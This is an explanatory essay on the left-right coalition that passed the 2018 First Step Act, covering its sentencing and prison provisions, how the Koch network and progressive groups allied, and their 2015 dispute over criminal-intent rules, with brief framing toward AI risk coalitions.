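# The left-right coalition behind the 2018 First Step Act and its lessons for AI risk coalitions

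## What did the First Step Act change, and whose consent did it need?

The First Step Act of 2018 (Public Law 115-391) is a US federal law that shortened some prison sentences and changed how federal prisons prepare people for release. President Donald Trump signed it on December 21, 2018, after both houses of Congress passed it by wide margins. Its backers, who opposed each other on most other questions, included the Koch network (Koch Industries and the advocacy groups and foundations that Charles and David Koch and allied donors funded), progressive organizers, civil liberties groups and the Trump White House. Since 2025, people worried about the risks of AI have tried to build alliances across the same party lines, and the Act is a recent example of such an alliance getting a bill through Congress.

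The act combined prison reform with sentencing reform. Prison reform, or back-end reform, deals with what happens after sentencing, including programs, credits, and early transfer to home confinement. Sentencing reform, or front-end reform, changes how long a sentence the law requires or allows. Much of the fight over the bill was about whether it should include sentencing reform.

### The federal prison system before the act

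The Bureau of Prisons, an agency of the Department of Justice, holds people serving sentences for federal crimes. Most American prisoners are in state prisons, and the act did not change state sentences.

The Bureau of Prisons counted 24,640 people in its custody in 1980 and 219,298 at the peak in 2013, almost nine times as many. In *The Federal Prison Population Buildup* (2014), the Congressional Research Service calculated that the federal prison population rose by about 12,000 in total from 1930 to 1980, and by an average of 5,900 a year after that.

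Congress caused a good part of this itself. Before the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a federal prisoner could seek parole after a third of the sentence or ten years, whichever came first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentencing* (2015). The 1984 act ended parole, so people served close to the full sentence a judge announced. Congress then added mandatory minimums in 1986, 1988 and 1990. These laws set the shortest prison term a judge may impose for an offense, even when a defendant seems to deserve less. The Bureau of Prisons, in its history of the agency, also points to campaigns against illegal drugs and illegal immigration, which pushed up convictions in the 1990s.

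When Congress passed the act in 2018, the federal prison population had already been falling for five years, to 181,698, about 17 percent below its peak. The Congressional Research Service reports in *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) that some members still feared the Bureau of Prisons' budget would take money from the Justice Department's other work. Others cared more about the effects of imprisonment on families and job prospects, or wanted to undo the tough-on-crime laws of the 1980s and early 1990s.

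### What changed inside the prisons

Good-time credit is time off for good behavior. The old statute allowed up to 54 days for each year of the term, which the Bureau of Prisons read as each year actually served. Prisoners who left early earned no credit on the part of the sentence they didn't serve, so the maximum was in practice about 47 days for each year of the sentence the judge imposed. With perfect behavior, a prisoner with a ten-year sentence was released after eight years and 260 days. The act ties the 54 days to the sentence imposed, so the same prisoner can now leave after about eight years and 190 days. Seventy days is a modest gain for one person, but Congress extended it to anyone whose offense dated from November 1, 1987 or later, which included nearly everyone then serving a fixed federal term of more than a year.

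The act introduced earned-time credit for prisoners who take part in programs such as drug treatment, job training or academic classes. A prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation, or 15 days if their risk of reoffending is minimum or low and has not gone up over two assessments in a row. The act required the Justice Department to build a system for scoring that risk as minimum, low, medium or high.

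These credits mostly change where a person serves the sentence, by moving them sooner to a halfway house or to home confinement under electronic monitoring. They can also start supervised release, the period of supervision that follows prison, up to 12 months early. Skeptical legislators could therefore accurately describe the credits as supervised transfer, and supporters could describe them just as accurately as a way home.

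Many prisoners cannot earn these time credits. The *First Step Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) excludes people convicted of offenses in 68 categories. These include genocide, treason and terrorism, but also carjacking, failure to register as a sex offender and possession of contraband in prison. The exclusion covers organizers and leaders of large-scale heroin and methamphetamine trafficking, and in comparable fentanyl cases it extends to ordinary participants. Prisoners with a final deportation order cannot use any credits they earn. People with excluded convictions keep their good-time credit and can still earn smaller rewards for program work, such as extra phone time and visits.

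The act also barred the use of restraints on pregnant prisoners, with narrow exceptions, and required the Bureau to place people within 500 driving miles of home where practicable. It changed compassionate release, which lets a court shorten a sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons" such as terminal illness. Previously only the Bureau could ask a court for this, but now a prisoner can ask directly if the Bureau refuses or lets 30 days pass. Congress authorized $75 million a year for 2019 through 2023 to run the new risk and program system, but it still had to approve the actual spending each year.

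### What changed in sentencing

A sentencing change is retroactive when it applies to people sentenced before the law changed. By default, a lighter federal penalty applies only to offenses committed after it takes effect. The act's sentencing reforms, in sections 401 to 404, depart from that default to different degrees. For people already in prison, how far each section departed from it mattered as much as the size of the cuts.

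Section 401 reduced mandatory minimums for repeat drug offenders. Traffickers whose offense carried a ten-year mandatory minimum had faced at least 20 years if they had one earlier drug felony and mandatory life if they had two. The act lowered these minimums to 15 and 25 years. It also narrowed which drug offenses count. Previously, any drug offense punishable by more than a year in prison counted. Now the earlier offense must carry a maximum sentence of at least ten years, and the offender must have served more than 12 months for it and been released within 15 years of the new crime. The act made the law harsher in one respect by also counting serious violent felonies.

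Section 402 widened the safety valve, which lets judges sentence low-level, nonviolent drug offenders below the mandatory minimum. Eligibility depends partly on criminal history points under the federal sentencing guidelines, which assign three points for a prior sentence of more than 13 months, two for most other sentences of at least 60 days, and one for the rest. Before the act, defendants with more than one point were ineligible. They can now have up to four, not counting points from one-point offenses, but a prior three-point offense or two-point violent offense still disqualifies them. Someone who had served two short jail terms for nonviolent offenses could now qualify.

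Section 404 of the First Step Act concerns crack cocaine sentences. Until 2010, 5 grams of crack triggered the same five-year minimum as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and 50 grams triggered the same ten-year minimum as 5,000. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which cut the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1. But it did not reduce the sentences of people already serving time under the old thresholds. The First Step Act lets them ask a court for the sentence they would have faced under the 2010 law, though the court may refuse.

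Section 403 ended the "stacking" of gun charges. The table sets it beside the other main provisions.

| Provision | Before | After | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-time credit (sec. 102) | About 47 days per year of sentence | 54 days per year of sentence | Current and future prisoners, for offenses since November 1, 1987 |
| Earned-time credit (sec. 101) | No such credit | 10 or 15 days per 30 days of programs | Current and future prisoners outside the 68 exclusions, for programs completed after enactment |
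| Repeat drug offenses (sec. 401) | 20 years with one prior; life with two | 15 years; 25 years | Anyone not yet sentenced on December 21, 2018 |
| Safety valve (sec. 402) | At most one history point | Up to four, with limits | Convictions entered on or after December 21, 2018 |
| Stacked gun counts (sec. 403) | 25 years for each count after the first | 25 years only after an earlier final conviction | Anyone not yet sentenced on December 21, 2018 |
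| Crack sentences (sec. 404) | 2010 thresholds closed to people already serving time | Courts may apply them | People sentenced for offenses before August 3, 2010 |

The good-time and crack sentencing provisions were fully retroactive, so they covered people already serving sentences. Sections 401 and 403 applied to earlier offenses only if the defendant had not yet been sentenced. A defendant with two earlier serious drug felonies who received a life sentence on December 20, 2018 kept it, while a co-defendant with the same record who was sentenced two days later faced a minimum of 25 years.

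### Three gun counts under the old rule and the new

Section 924(c) of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who uses or carries a gun during a violent or drug trafficking crime, or possesses one to further it. The minimum sentence is five years, rising to seven if the person brandishes the gun and ten if it goes off. Each term is added to the others and to the sentence for the underlying crime. A "second or subsequent conviction" used to carry 25 years, and the courts let the second conviction come from the same trial as the first, so a person with no record could be sentenced as a repeat offender.

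Take a first-time defendant with three counts of possessing a gun during drug deals, all in one indictment:

- Old rule: 5 + 25 + 25 = 55 years
- New rule: 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 years

*Hewitt v. United States*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, also gives a total of 55 years under the old law. The new figure follows from section 403, which keeps the 25-year minimum only for an offense that occurs after an earlier section 924(c) conviction has become final.

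Weldon Angelos was sentenced under the old stacking rule. He was 24, a first offender, and had carried a handgun to two $350 marijuana sales; police found more guns when they searched his home. Both sides agreed that the other charges merited about six to eight years. Paul Cassell, the federal judge who sentenced him, describes the case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Mandatory Minimum Reform Will Work with "Stacked" Charges*. In November 2004 he called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" but imposed it because the statute left him no choice. Earlier that day he had given 262 months (just under 22 years) to a man who beat a 68-year-old woman to death. Cassell asked Congress to keep the 25-year term for people who had already been to prison and offended again, and section 403 comes close to that. He cited a Sentencing Commission estimate that the change would benefit only about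 60 defendants a year.

Unlike Angelos, some of them had committed violent crimes. A Supreme Court brief by Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois and other senators describes section 403 as a significant cut in minimums for certain violent crimes. Johnnie Carter, for example, took part in a string of armed bank robberies in 2007 and had three gun counts at the seven-year rate. His minimum for those counts was 57 years, and today it would be 21. But Carter was sentenced before the act, so the lower minimum did not apply to him. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out the last way for such prisoners to benefit from the change, holding six to three in *Rutherford v. United States* that a prisoner cannot use the gap between the old penalty and the new one as grounds for compassionate release. The majority reasoned that Congress had chosen to leave those sentences standing, and that a court could not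 treat that choice as a compelling reason to undo them.

A year earlier, the Court had ruled more favorably for a smaller group of defendants. In *Hewitt v. United States* (text at FindLaw), it held 5–4 that the lighter penalties apply when a court has thrown out a pre-2018 sentence and must impose a new one. The Act applies the lighter penalties if a sentence "has not been imposed", and the majority reasoned that a vacated sentence no longer counts as imposed.

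### Whose consent the bill needed

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. In 2018 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, so everyone who could block the bill alone, or nearly alone, was a Republican.

In the House, Speaker Paul Ryan and other majority leaders decided what came to a vote, and a bill they favored needed only a simple majority. In the Senate, sentencing bills went through the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, could decline to take up a bill he thought too weak. Majority Leader Mitch McConnell of Kentucky controlled the Senate's calendar, so he could stop the bill without arguing against it or holding a vote, by giving the floor time to other business. Trump could veto the bill, and his opinion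 also influenced Republican senators who feared looking soft on crime.

No individual Democrat had such power, but Senate Democrats could block a bill as a group. Senators can prolong debate on most bills, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 51 seats, so even if united they would have needed nine votes from the other side. Twelve Republicans voted against the final bill, and without them it needed at least 21 Democrats or independents to reach 60. A bill that suited only conservatives could therefore pass the House and stall in the Senate. But a bill written to suit Democrats might never have reached the Senate floor, even if 60 senators would have voted for it.

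The bill also had to pass before the Congress ended on January 3, 2019, because unpassed bills expire at the end of a Congress. Democrats would then take over the House, which they had won in the November midterm elections.

The main dates were these:

- **October 2015.** A bipartisan group of senators introduces the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act (SRCA). It never passes, in 2015 or after its reintroduction in October 2017.
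- **May 7, 2018.** Representatives Doug Collins, a Georgia Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, introduce H.R. 5682, the first version of the First Step Act. This House bill contains prison reform and leaves sentencing laws alone.
- **May 22, 2018.** The House passes it, 360-59.
- **November 14, 2018.** Trump endorses a version with sentencing reform added.
- **November 15, 2018.** Grassley introduces that version in the Senate.
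- **December 13, 2018.** McConnell, who had said a vote would wait until 2019, places a revised text inside S. 756, an unrelated bill on ocean debris.
- **December 18, 2018.** The Senate passes it, 87-12.
- **December 20, 2018.** The House agrees to the Senate's text, 358-36.
- **December 21, 2018.** Trump signs it.

The law still carries the heading of the bill that McConnell borrowed, which calls it an act "to reauthorize and amend the Marine Debris Act". Nearly the same number of House members voted for the bill in May and December, but the opposition shifted from mostly Democrats to Republicans. Democrats cast most of the 59 House votes against it in May, but none in either chamber voted against it in December, when the text included sentencing reform.

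## Why did the Koch network, progressive organizers and civil liberties groups work together?

When the House took up the bill in 2018, many of the groups behind it had already worked together for at least three years. They agreed, for different reasons, that American prisons held too many people for too long. They also needed each other. Progressive groups could not get a federal bill through a Republican Congress without conservative partners. Republican legislators wanted to hear from conservatives they trusted that voting for shorter sentences would not ruin them politically.

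### How Van Jones and Mark Holden became allies

Van Jones, a progressive organizer and CNN commentator, advised President Obama on green jobs in 2009. He had reason to dislike Charles and David Koch. In July 2015, he recalled on Democracy Now!'s *Strange Bedfellows* that Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group they funded, led the campaign that drove him out of the White House. In January 2011, the brothers held a retreat for donors and politicians in Rancho Mirage, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Hundreds march outside Koch brothers’ retreat* describes environmentalists, union members and liberal activists surging toward helmeted police. Jones spoke at a counter-event that the campaign group Common Cause held nearby, and TheBlaze's *Van Jones Attacks Conservative Koch Brothers Using Slavery Metaphor* (2011) quotes him as saying, "We will not live on a national plantation."

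Mark Holden, the general counsel of Koch Industries, later became the public face of the company's work on criminal justice. In the early 1980s, he had worked as a prison guard in Worcester, Massachusetts, to help pay for college, and some of the prisoners were people he had gone to school with. According to Stand Together's *Can We Agree On Anything Anymore?*, the Koch network's own account, Jones was leading a big protest against the company and met Holden by chance at a Washington event not long afterward. Press reports from 2011 describe Jones only as an invited speaker at the protest, so the network's account may slightly exaggerate his role.

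Jones's closest partner was Jessica Jackson. Together they founded #cut50, a bipartisan group that aimed to halve the number of people behind bars within ten years. She tells her story in Doha Debates' *Negotiating a criminal justice bill across party lines* (2022). She was 22, with a two-month-old baby, when her husband went to prison for a drug-related offense. She then trained as a lawyer, represented people on death row, and met Jones after he spoke in her home town.

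Around the same time, Jones was arguing on CNN's *Crossfire* with Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. By Jackson's account, Jones described #cut50 during a commercial break, and Gingrich replied that he too wanted to close prisons but that Jones was explaining it badly to conservatives. Gingrich told him to talk about bloated government to fiscal conservatives, redemption to Christians and government overreach to libertarians. Jones was taken aback, but he hadn't converted Gingrich, whose view was already public. The New York Times reports that in 2012 Gingrich co-wrote an op-ed with Pat Nolan, a former Republican legislator who had served time on a racketeering charge. The op-ed supported a California bill to reconsider the sentences of people serving life without parole for crimes committed as juveniles. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill ten days later.

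In 2015 Jones and Gingrich hosted a summit on criminal justice in Washington. Jones expected a hundred people for an hour, but he says 700 came, including ten members of Congress, three governors and two cabinet secretaries. Jackson remembers about 800. Both recall that when they listened with their eyes closed, they couldn't tell the Republicans from the Democrats.

Jones defended the partnership by arguing that nobody could close prisons without Republicans, who held Congress and, by his count, 30 statehouses. He also called prison labor slavery and compared the restrictions people face after release to Jim Crow segregation, moral arguments that few Republicans would have made. He acknowledged that the alliance was limited to prisons. Green for All, an environmental group he belonged to, was fighting Koch Industries "every day of the week".

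### Koch's stated reasons and the critics' suspicions

Holden explained the company's reasons in Bill Keller's *Is Charles Koch a Closet Liberal?* (2016), an interview for The Marshall Project, a newsroom that covers criminal justice. He first said that the United States had a two-tier system in which wealthy defendants fared far better than poor ones. He also said that Congress had created so many crimes (between 4,500 and 6,000, by estimates he cited), and attached such heavy minimum sentences to some of them, that prosecutors could frighten innocent people into pleading guilty. He described the system as a failed big-government program, which made reform a natural cause for Charles Koch, who calls himself a classical liberal and wants a smaller state. Keller objected that public defenders, drug treatment and better schools might use up the money saved by shorter sentences. Holden replied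 that reform would still save billions.

Charles Koch has said a criminal case against his company drew him into the issue. In 1995 the Koch refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, discovered that someone had filed an inaccurate report to the state regulator about its emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. Holden says employees promptly told the regulator. Federal prosecutors alleged a cover-up and brought 97 counts, which they later cut to seven. They finally dropped all charges against the four employees they had indicted, and the company pleaded guilty over the original report. Holden says Koch then wondered how people without the company's resources coped with such a prosecution.

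The Intercept (2015) gives a less favorable account. Before the indictment, other investigations had forced the company to pay a record civil penalty for hundreds of oil spills in six states. The Justice Department under George W. Bush, whom the Kochs had supported, then settled the benzene case for $20 million, which reporters called a "sweetheart deal".

Holden's own accounts don't quite match either. In 2016 he told Keller that Koch got involved in reform after the case. In 2019 he wrote in *The Evolution of Criminal Justice Reform* that Charles Koch had been a tireless advocate for decades before the case. Koch's motive looks like a company's grievance in the first account and a lifelong conviction in the second.

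Critics inferred that the company instead wanted to make corporations harder to prosecute, chiefly through stricter rules on criminal intent. A 2015 article in The Intercept was titled *Koch “Alliance” on Criminal Justice Reform Exposed as Trojan Horse*. Some of the better evidence comes from reporting by Jane Mayer of The New Yorker, quoted in Gawker's *How Sincere Is the Koch Brothers’ Commitment to Criminal Justice Reform?*, on Koch's grants to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. In 2004 the company helped the association start a project on defending white-collar suspects. Norman Reimer of the association also asked for years for money for public defenders, but did not receive a six-figure grant until 2014. Koch spent more than ten times as much on corporate-image advertising that year. Reimer nevertheless called the company's support "deeply principled".

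The Kochs' political spending raised doubts too. Lavender pointed out in *What's Up with the Koch Brothers and Criminal Justice Reform?* that they had strongly backed some of the leading Republican opponents of reform. They had also supported the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promoted mandatory minimums and three-strikes laws in the states. Holden answered that Koch's membership had nothing to do with those policies, and that the council had since come to support reform.

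When Keller asked Holden about self-interest, Holden said that Koch had stopped asking job applicants about criminal records and so had more people to hire from. He added that the company would always be able to defend itself in court. That doesn't really answer the suspicion of self-interest, because even a company with excellent lawyers gains from a law that is harder to break.

The grants suggest that Koch cared about white-collar defendants first, but the First Step Act is evidence that its later interest in other prisoners was sincere. Koch Industries pressed for the act even though it contains no general rule on criminal intent and nothing that would have helped the Corpus Christi refinery. By early 2018 the network was also putting millions into research on how former prisoners can resettle in Texas and three other states, The Texas Tribune (2018) reported. Gawker's own conclusion,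 that Charles Koch is mainly committed to small government, explains more of the record than charity or a plot. Someone who wants a smaller state can sincerely favor both shorter drug sentences and weaker environmental enforcement.

### The Coalition for Public Safety

On February 19, 2015, seven national organizations announced a joint campaign called the Coalition for Public Safety. Its launch release, *Leading Conservative, Progressive Groups Join Forces to Launch Nation's Largest Coalition* (2015), includes a statement from the head or policy director of each organization. All seven wanted reform but stressed different things.

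| Partner | Type of group | Reason given at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | Civil liberties | Both parties caused over-incarceration by competing to be tough on crime, so both must help undo it |
| Leadership Conference Education Fund | Civil rights | Thirty years of policy fell hardest on African American, Latino and low-income communities |
| Center for American Progress | Liberal think tank | A broken system is destroying families, especially in communities of color |
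| FreedomWorks | Aligned with the Tea Party | Imprisonment on this scale is unaffordable and morally wrong, and it divides families |
| Americans for Tax Reform | Anti-tax | The system costs taxpayers too much and harms the families of offenders and victims |
| Faith & Freedom Coalition | Religious conservative | Prisoners who want to change deserve a path to rehabilitation |
| Right on Crime | Conservative justice reform | Nonviolent offenders leave prison more dangerous than they went in |

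Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, said the country should judge success by how few crimes people commit and how few go unpunished, not by the number of prisoners. #cut50, however, was named for its goal of cutting the prison population by 50%. So two supporters of the same bill could disagree about whether having fewer prisoners was an achievement in itself.

Koch Industries, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, and the philanthropist couple Laura and John Arnold funded the coalition. Its budget was more than $5 million, according to The Hill's *Kochs, liberal groups team up on criminal justice reform*. Ford's grant record, *Coalition for Public Safety* (2015), lists $500,000 toward the launch, less than a tenth of the total. Christine Leonard, who had worked on drug policy in the Obama White House, ran the coalition at first. Holly Harris, a Kentucky Republican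 who had once worked for Mitch McConnell, led its advocacy arm, the Justice Action Network, which worked with legislators of both parties.

The partners meant to start with what they already agreed on. Anthony Romero, the ACLU's executive director, was willing to begin with civil asset forfeiture, which lets police keep property they seize from people they have not charged with a crime. "Let's go with that and put the points on the board," he told reporters, according to The Nation's *One Thing Republicans and Democrats Are Starting to Work Together On*. That July, Romero and Holden co-wrote a Politico article supporting the SAFE Justice Act, a bipartisan House bill, according to The Plea Bargaining Blog's *ACLU and Koch Industries Partner on Overcriminalization* (2015).

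Two groups outside the founding seven did much of the work in 2018. FAMM, formerly Families Against Mandatory Minimums, had long fought harsh federal sentences by organizing prisoners' families and lobbying. The American Conservative Union's foundation ran a center for criminal justice reform. *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System* (Hopwood 2019) describes both from the inside. Shon Hopwood, a legal scholar who served ten years in federal prison for armed bank robberies, sat on FAMM's board and informally advised the White House while the bill was moving. Kevin Ring, FAMM's president, had written mandatory minimum laws before going to prison himself, and he told lawmakers what it was like to be separated from his children. Pat Nolan, by then at the American Conservative Union Foundation, argued in White House meetings that giving people a second chance was a moral duty.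 Like Jackson, Ring and Nolan first took up the cause for personal reasons.

Hopwood thinks the conservative groups were indispensable because they supplied political cover, meaning support from a politician's own side that makes a risky vote safer. The Marshall Project's *Where Right Meets Left* (2015) noted when the coalition launched that liberals gained some protection too. An opponent would struggle to call a Democrat soft on crime for backing a bill that the Koch brothers also backed.

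### Donors, and a story for each side

The most detailed study of the alliance is *Reform Nation* (2023), by Colleen Eren, a sociologist at William Paterson University. Eren interviewed donors, celebrities, and the leaders of advocacy groups on the left and right. According to Campbell's review of the book, she conducted 53 interviews between 2019 and 2021, including some with formerly imprisoned activists. Her interviewees knew the campaign well, but most were describing a success they had helped bring about. They are better witnesses to how the partners saw each other than to what influenced any particular senator.

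Wealthy donors are prominent in Eren's account. Doug Deason, a conservative funder from Texas, had a particular influence on the act. Eren also interviewed Laura Arnold and the investors Dan Loeb and Michael Novogratz. Some donors took up individual prisoners' cases and paid for research and a growing class of professional advocates. Eren said in *Historic Bipartisan Justice Reform Turns Five* (2023), an interview published by the Arnolds' organization, Arnold Ventures, that the whole field shifts when a big foundation chooses a priority. She cited an estimate that institutional donors gave about $600 million to the cause in 2021.

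The donors had varied interests. In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.75 million to launch a group working on state prison policy (Toner 2016, *Supporting the Launch of the Alliance for Safety and Justice*). It also listed risks from advanced AI among its focus areas.

Eren calls this kind of politics "philanthrocapitalist" and sees power concentrated among a few people in business, politics and entertainment. Campbell adds that the newcomers had more say than longtime grassroots activists, whom they sometimes brought in mainly to retell traumatic experiences. Hopwood disagrees about how much power the money bought in Congress. He says the reform lobby had far fewer resources than the insurance or drug industries, and legislators knew that few Americans vote on criminal justice alone. He gives more credit to politicians such as Doug Collins and Hakeem Jeffries, who assembled the House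 bill and the votes for it. Both accounts can be right, since donors can decide which organizations exist and what they work on without being able to deliver votes in the Senate.

Eren found that reformers on the left favored a story of exodus, in which mass incarceration continues the history of slavery and the country has to escape from it. Those on the right preferred a story of redemption, in which individuals do wrong, are punished, and deserve a second chance. Conservatives also tended to say "overincarceration", which implies that prison is a sound institution that has grown too large. Eren thinks the coalition benefited from having both stories, because advocates on each side appealed to their own political camp without giving up their own story.

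Both stories came up on a 2015 Democracy Now! broadcast, where Jones spoke of slavery and Holden spoke of second chances and the Bill of Rights. The division wasn't strict, though. Charles Koch and Holden wrote in a 2015 op-ed carried by the Daily Herald that overcriminalization "undermines race relations". And Gingrich, in effect, advised Jones on how a progressive could tell the redemption story to a Republican.

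### Did the partners agree on the problem?

The political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles call this kind of alliance transpartisan. According to New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform*, each side of a transpartisan coalition reaches the same position by reasoning from its own principles. In an ordinary compromise, moderates meet in the middle, but a transpartisan coalition can include people with strong views, as long as those views lead to the same bill.

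In *The Consensus Myth in Criminal Justice Reform* (2018), Benjamin Levin, a law professor then at the University of Colorado, doubts that these groups agreed on what was wrong with criminal law. He distinguishes two criticisms that reformers often treat as one. In the "over" frame, criminal law is necessary, but the country has exceeded the right amount of imprisonment. In the "mass" frame, the problem is what criminal law does to poor and minority communities and how it deepens inequalities of power. Someone with the second view could accept that every prisoner was guilty as charged and object just as strongly.

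The two views imply different remedies. A reformer in the "over" frame sees ending the stacking of gun charges as correcting a large error. A reformer in the "mass" frame may welcome the shorter sentences but still ask why defendants keep coming from the same neighborhoods, a problem the act does not address.

Levin says that the split doesn't follow party lines, and #cut50 illustrates this. Jones described mass incarceration as a racial crime, in the language of the "mass" frame, but his organization's goal was a 50 percent cut, which is a question of quantity. A numerical goal helps when conservatives have to support it. Levin worries that this pragmatism will make the deeper criticism harder to press later, because reformers who keep presenting the problem as one of excess imply that a smaller version of the same system would be acceptable.

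Hopwood disputes a cruder version of the skeptical case, that conservatives only wanted to save money. In *The Fight for the First Step Act*, a post on Michael Santos's website Prison Professors, he says that in 18 months of advocacy he never heard a conservative advocate give savings as their reason for supporting the bill. They talked to him about public safety, fairness and second chances. He concedes that they made financial arguments in public, and the 2015 launch statements do mention taxpayers and unsustainable costs. Hopwood was their ally and may have heard their most attractive reasons. But he worked with them for months, often when they had no audience to persuade, so his report deserves more weight than an outsider's guess about their motives.

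It doesn't refute Levin, however, because a conservative who believes deeply in second chances can still think that prison is basically sound and merely overused. Hopwood cites Levin's article and accepts that the two sides differ over why the system needs reform and how to carry it out, but he replies that they can still agree on most reforms.

People who wanted a smaller state and people who wanted racial justice could both support a single bill with shorter mandatory minimums and more time credits. Their different reasons mattered more once they had to decide what to demand and what to give up, as with criminal intent and, in 2018, whether to accept a bill without sentencing reform. Those reasons also mattered for what would come next. Hopwood expected the act to give politicians the confidence to take further steps, while by Levin's argument a modest success could make the rest of the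 system look legitimate.

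## How did the dispute over criminal intent divide the coalition?

Members of the Coalition for Public Safety fell out in public in November 2015, nine months after launching it. Republicans in both chambers had proposed requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind for almost every federal crime, including many for which Congress had never mentioned one. Koch Industries, one of the coalition's main funders, backed the proposal, but the Center for American Progress, a founding member, thought it would cripple the enforcement of environmental and food safety law. Several leading Republicans also insisted that no sentencing bill should pass without the proposal, so the dispute threatened the effort to shorten sentences too.

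### Guilty minds, and crimes that need none

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a particular state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Depending on the statute, prosecutors may have to prove that the defendant acted on purpose, knew what they were doing, ignored a risk or was merely careless. Knowledge normally means knowledge of the facts, not of the law. Someone who takes a stranger's coat, thinking it is their own, is not a thief, but someone who knows whose coat it is can't escape conviction by saying they didn't know theft was illegal.

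Strict liability offenses require proof of the act but not of any mental state, such as intent. A default mens rea rule adds an intent requirement to any criminal statute that doesn't state one.

Federal courts already fill many of these gaps, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea Reform* explains. When a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Supreme Court usually presumes that the defendant must have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, especially if the penalty is heavy. In *Staples v. United States*, it held that the government had to prove that a man facing up to ten years in prison for possessing an unregistered machine gun knew the gun could fire automatically. But the Court drops this presumption for "public welfare" offenses, which protect health and safety and usually carry light penalties. As a result, many of the true strict-liability crimes, which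 require no proof of a guilty state of mind, are ones that businesses commit.

### One shipment of melons under three rules

Suppose a packing plant's washing equipment fails and the manager ships cantaloupes contaminated with listeria to another state. Federal food law makes it a misdemeanor to ship adulterated food across state lines, punishable by up to a year in prison, and mentions no state of mind. (The main criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act already require negligence or knowledge, so neither proposal would have changed them much.)

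Under existing law, prosecutors must prove that the company shipped the fruit, that the fruit was contaminated when it left, and that the manager had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. They don't have to prove that the manager knew about it.

The House proposal was the *Criminal Code Improvement Act of 2015* (U.S. Congress, 2015), or H.R. 4002. If the law required no state of mind for an offense, the bill provided that "the state of mind the Government must prove is knowing". If a reasonable person would also have had no reason to think the conduct unlawful, prosecutors would have to show that the defendant "knew, or had reason to believe," that it was. This extra protection would seldom help a melon packer, because anyone in the trade knows that selling contaminated food is illegal, so the knowledge requirement would matter much more. The bill didn't specify which elements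 of an offense a defendant had to know about, but if courts applied the requirement to the contamination, a manager who was unaware of it would go free.

The Senate proposal, the *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2015* (S. 2298; U.S. Senate, 2015), was tougher on prosecutors. They would have to prove that the defendant acted "willfully", meaning "with knowledge that the person's conduct was unlawful", on every element for which the statute named no state of mind. Congress could still create strict liability crimes, but the statute's text would now have to make that clear. The Congressional Research Service concluded that prosecutors would need to prove a willful violation of the food law, though it was unsure how a court would apply "willfully" to the contamination itself.

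S. 2298 made an exception for offenses whose danger to "life or limb" would be immediate, serious and obvious to any reasonable person. Prosecutors might have tried this argument against the melon packer, but shipping fruit is not inherently dangerous, so it would probably have failed. The likely outcomes are these:

| What the manager knew | Existing law | House proposal | Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
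| Nothing about the contamination | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| The fruit was contaminated, but the manager sincerely believed a rinse made it legal to ship | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| The fruit was contaminated and illegal to ship | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

### The rift of November 2015

The Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act (SRCA), which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in October 2015, cut mandatory minimums, mainly for lower-level drug offenders, and let judges apply many of the cuts to people already in prison. It also added prison programs like those Texas and other states had tried. The bill did not change what prosecutors had to prove. Marc Mauer of The Sentencing Project, a research and advocacy group, called it the most substantial reform legislation since the tough-on-crime movement began (Michigan Public, 2015).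 Several of its sentencing provisions returned in the First Step Act.

On criminal intent, the sponsors proposed only that the government list federal crimes and the state of mind each required, so that Congress could later fix defective statutes. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 15-5 that month. Bob Goodlatte of Virginia, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and John Conyers of Michigan, its senior Democrat, had introduced a narrower House version. The ABA Journal's *Bipartisan collaboration in the Senate increases chances* (2015) described it as close to the Senate bill on sentencing.

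Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced H.R. 4002 on November 16. Two days later, Goodlatte's committee approved it by voice vote, and Orrin Hatch of Utah introduced S. 2298 with fellow Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz, David Perdue and Rand Paul.

The coalition's partners were soon arguing in the press. Todd Cox of the Center for American Progress told HuffPost that the House bill would undermine "bedrock areas of regulatory safeguards", particularly on the environment and food. Jeffery Robinson of the ACLU said he had seen no evidence that the country over-imprisoned financiers and polluters. He called it dangerous to change every criminal statute without first learning which ones the bill would affect. But the ACLU thought a narrower version might be useful, so it did not campaign against the bill. Christine Leonard, the coalition's first director, had left that fall,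 and HuffPost linked the divisions over white-collar crime to turmoil in the group. Her office declined to comment, so the connection remains unproven.

Mark Holden, Koch's general counsel, replied that intent rules would help people "who never should have been in prison to begin with". Environmentalists suspected that Koch wanted to protect its own plants. According to the ABA Journal's *Should movement to ease criminal laws extend to white-collar offenders?*, Holden denied that the company was seeking a "get-out-of-jail free card". He also told HuffPost that Koch would not block other reforms if the final bill had no intent rules.

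The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an umbrella body of more than 200 organizations, made a broader case against the Senate bill in a letter to senators, *S.2298, the Mens Rea Reform Act of 2015 Will Adversely Impact*. It argued that poor communities and communities of color suffer most when companies pollute or sell unsafe products, and so would lose most if prosecutions became harder. It also argued that the bill would do nothing about what it considered the main causes of mass incarceration, such as mandatory minimums and misguided policing.

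### The hearing of January 20, 2016

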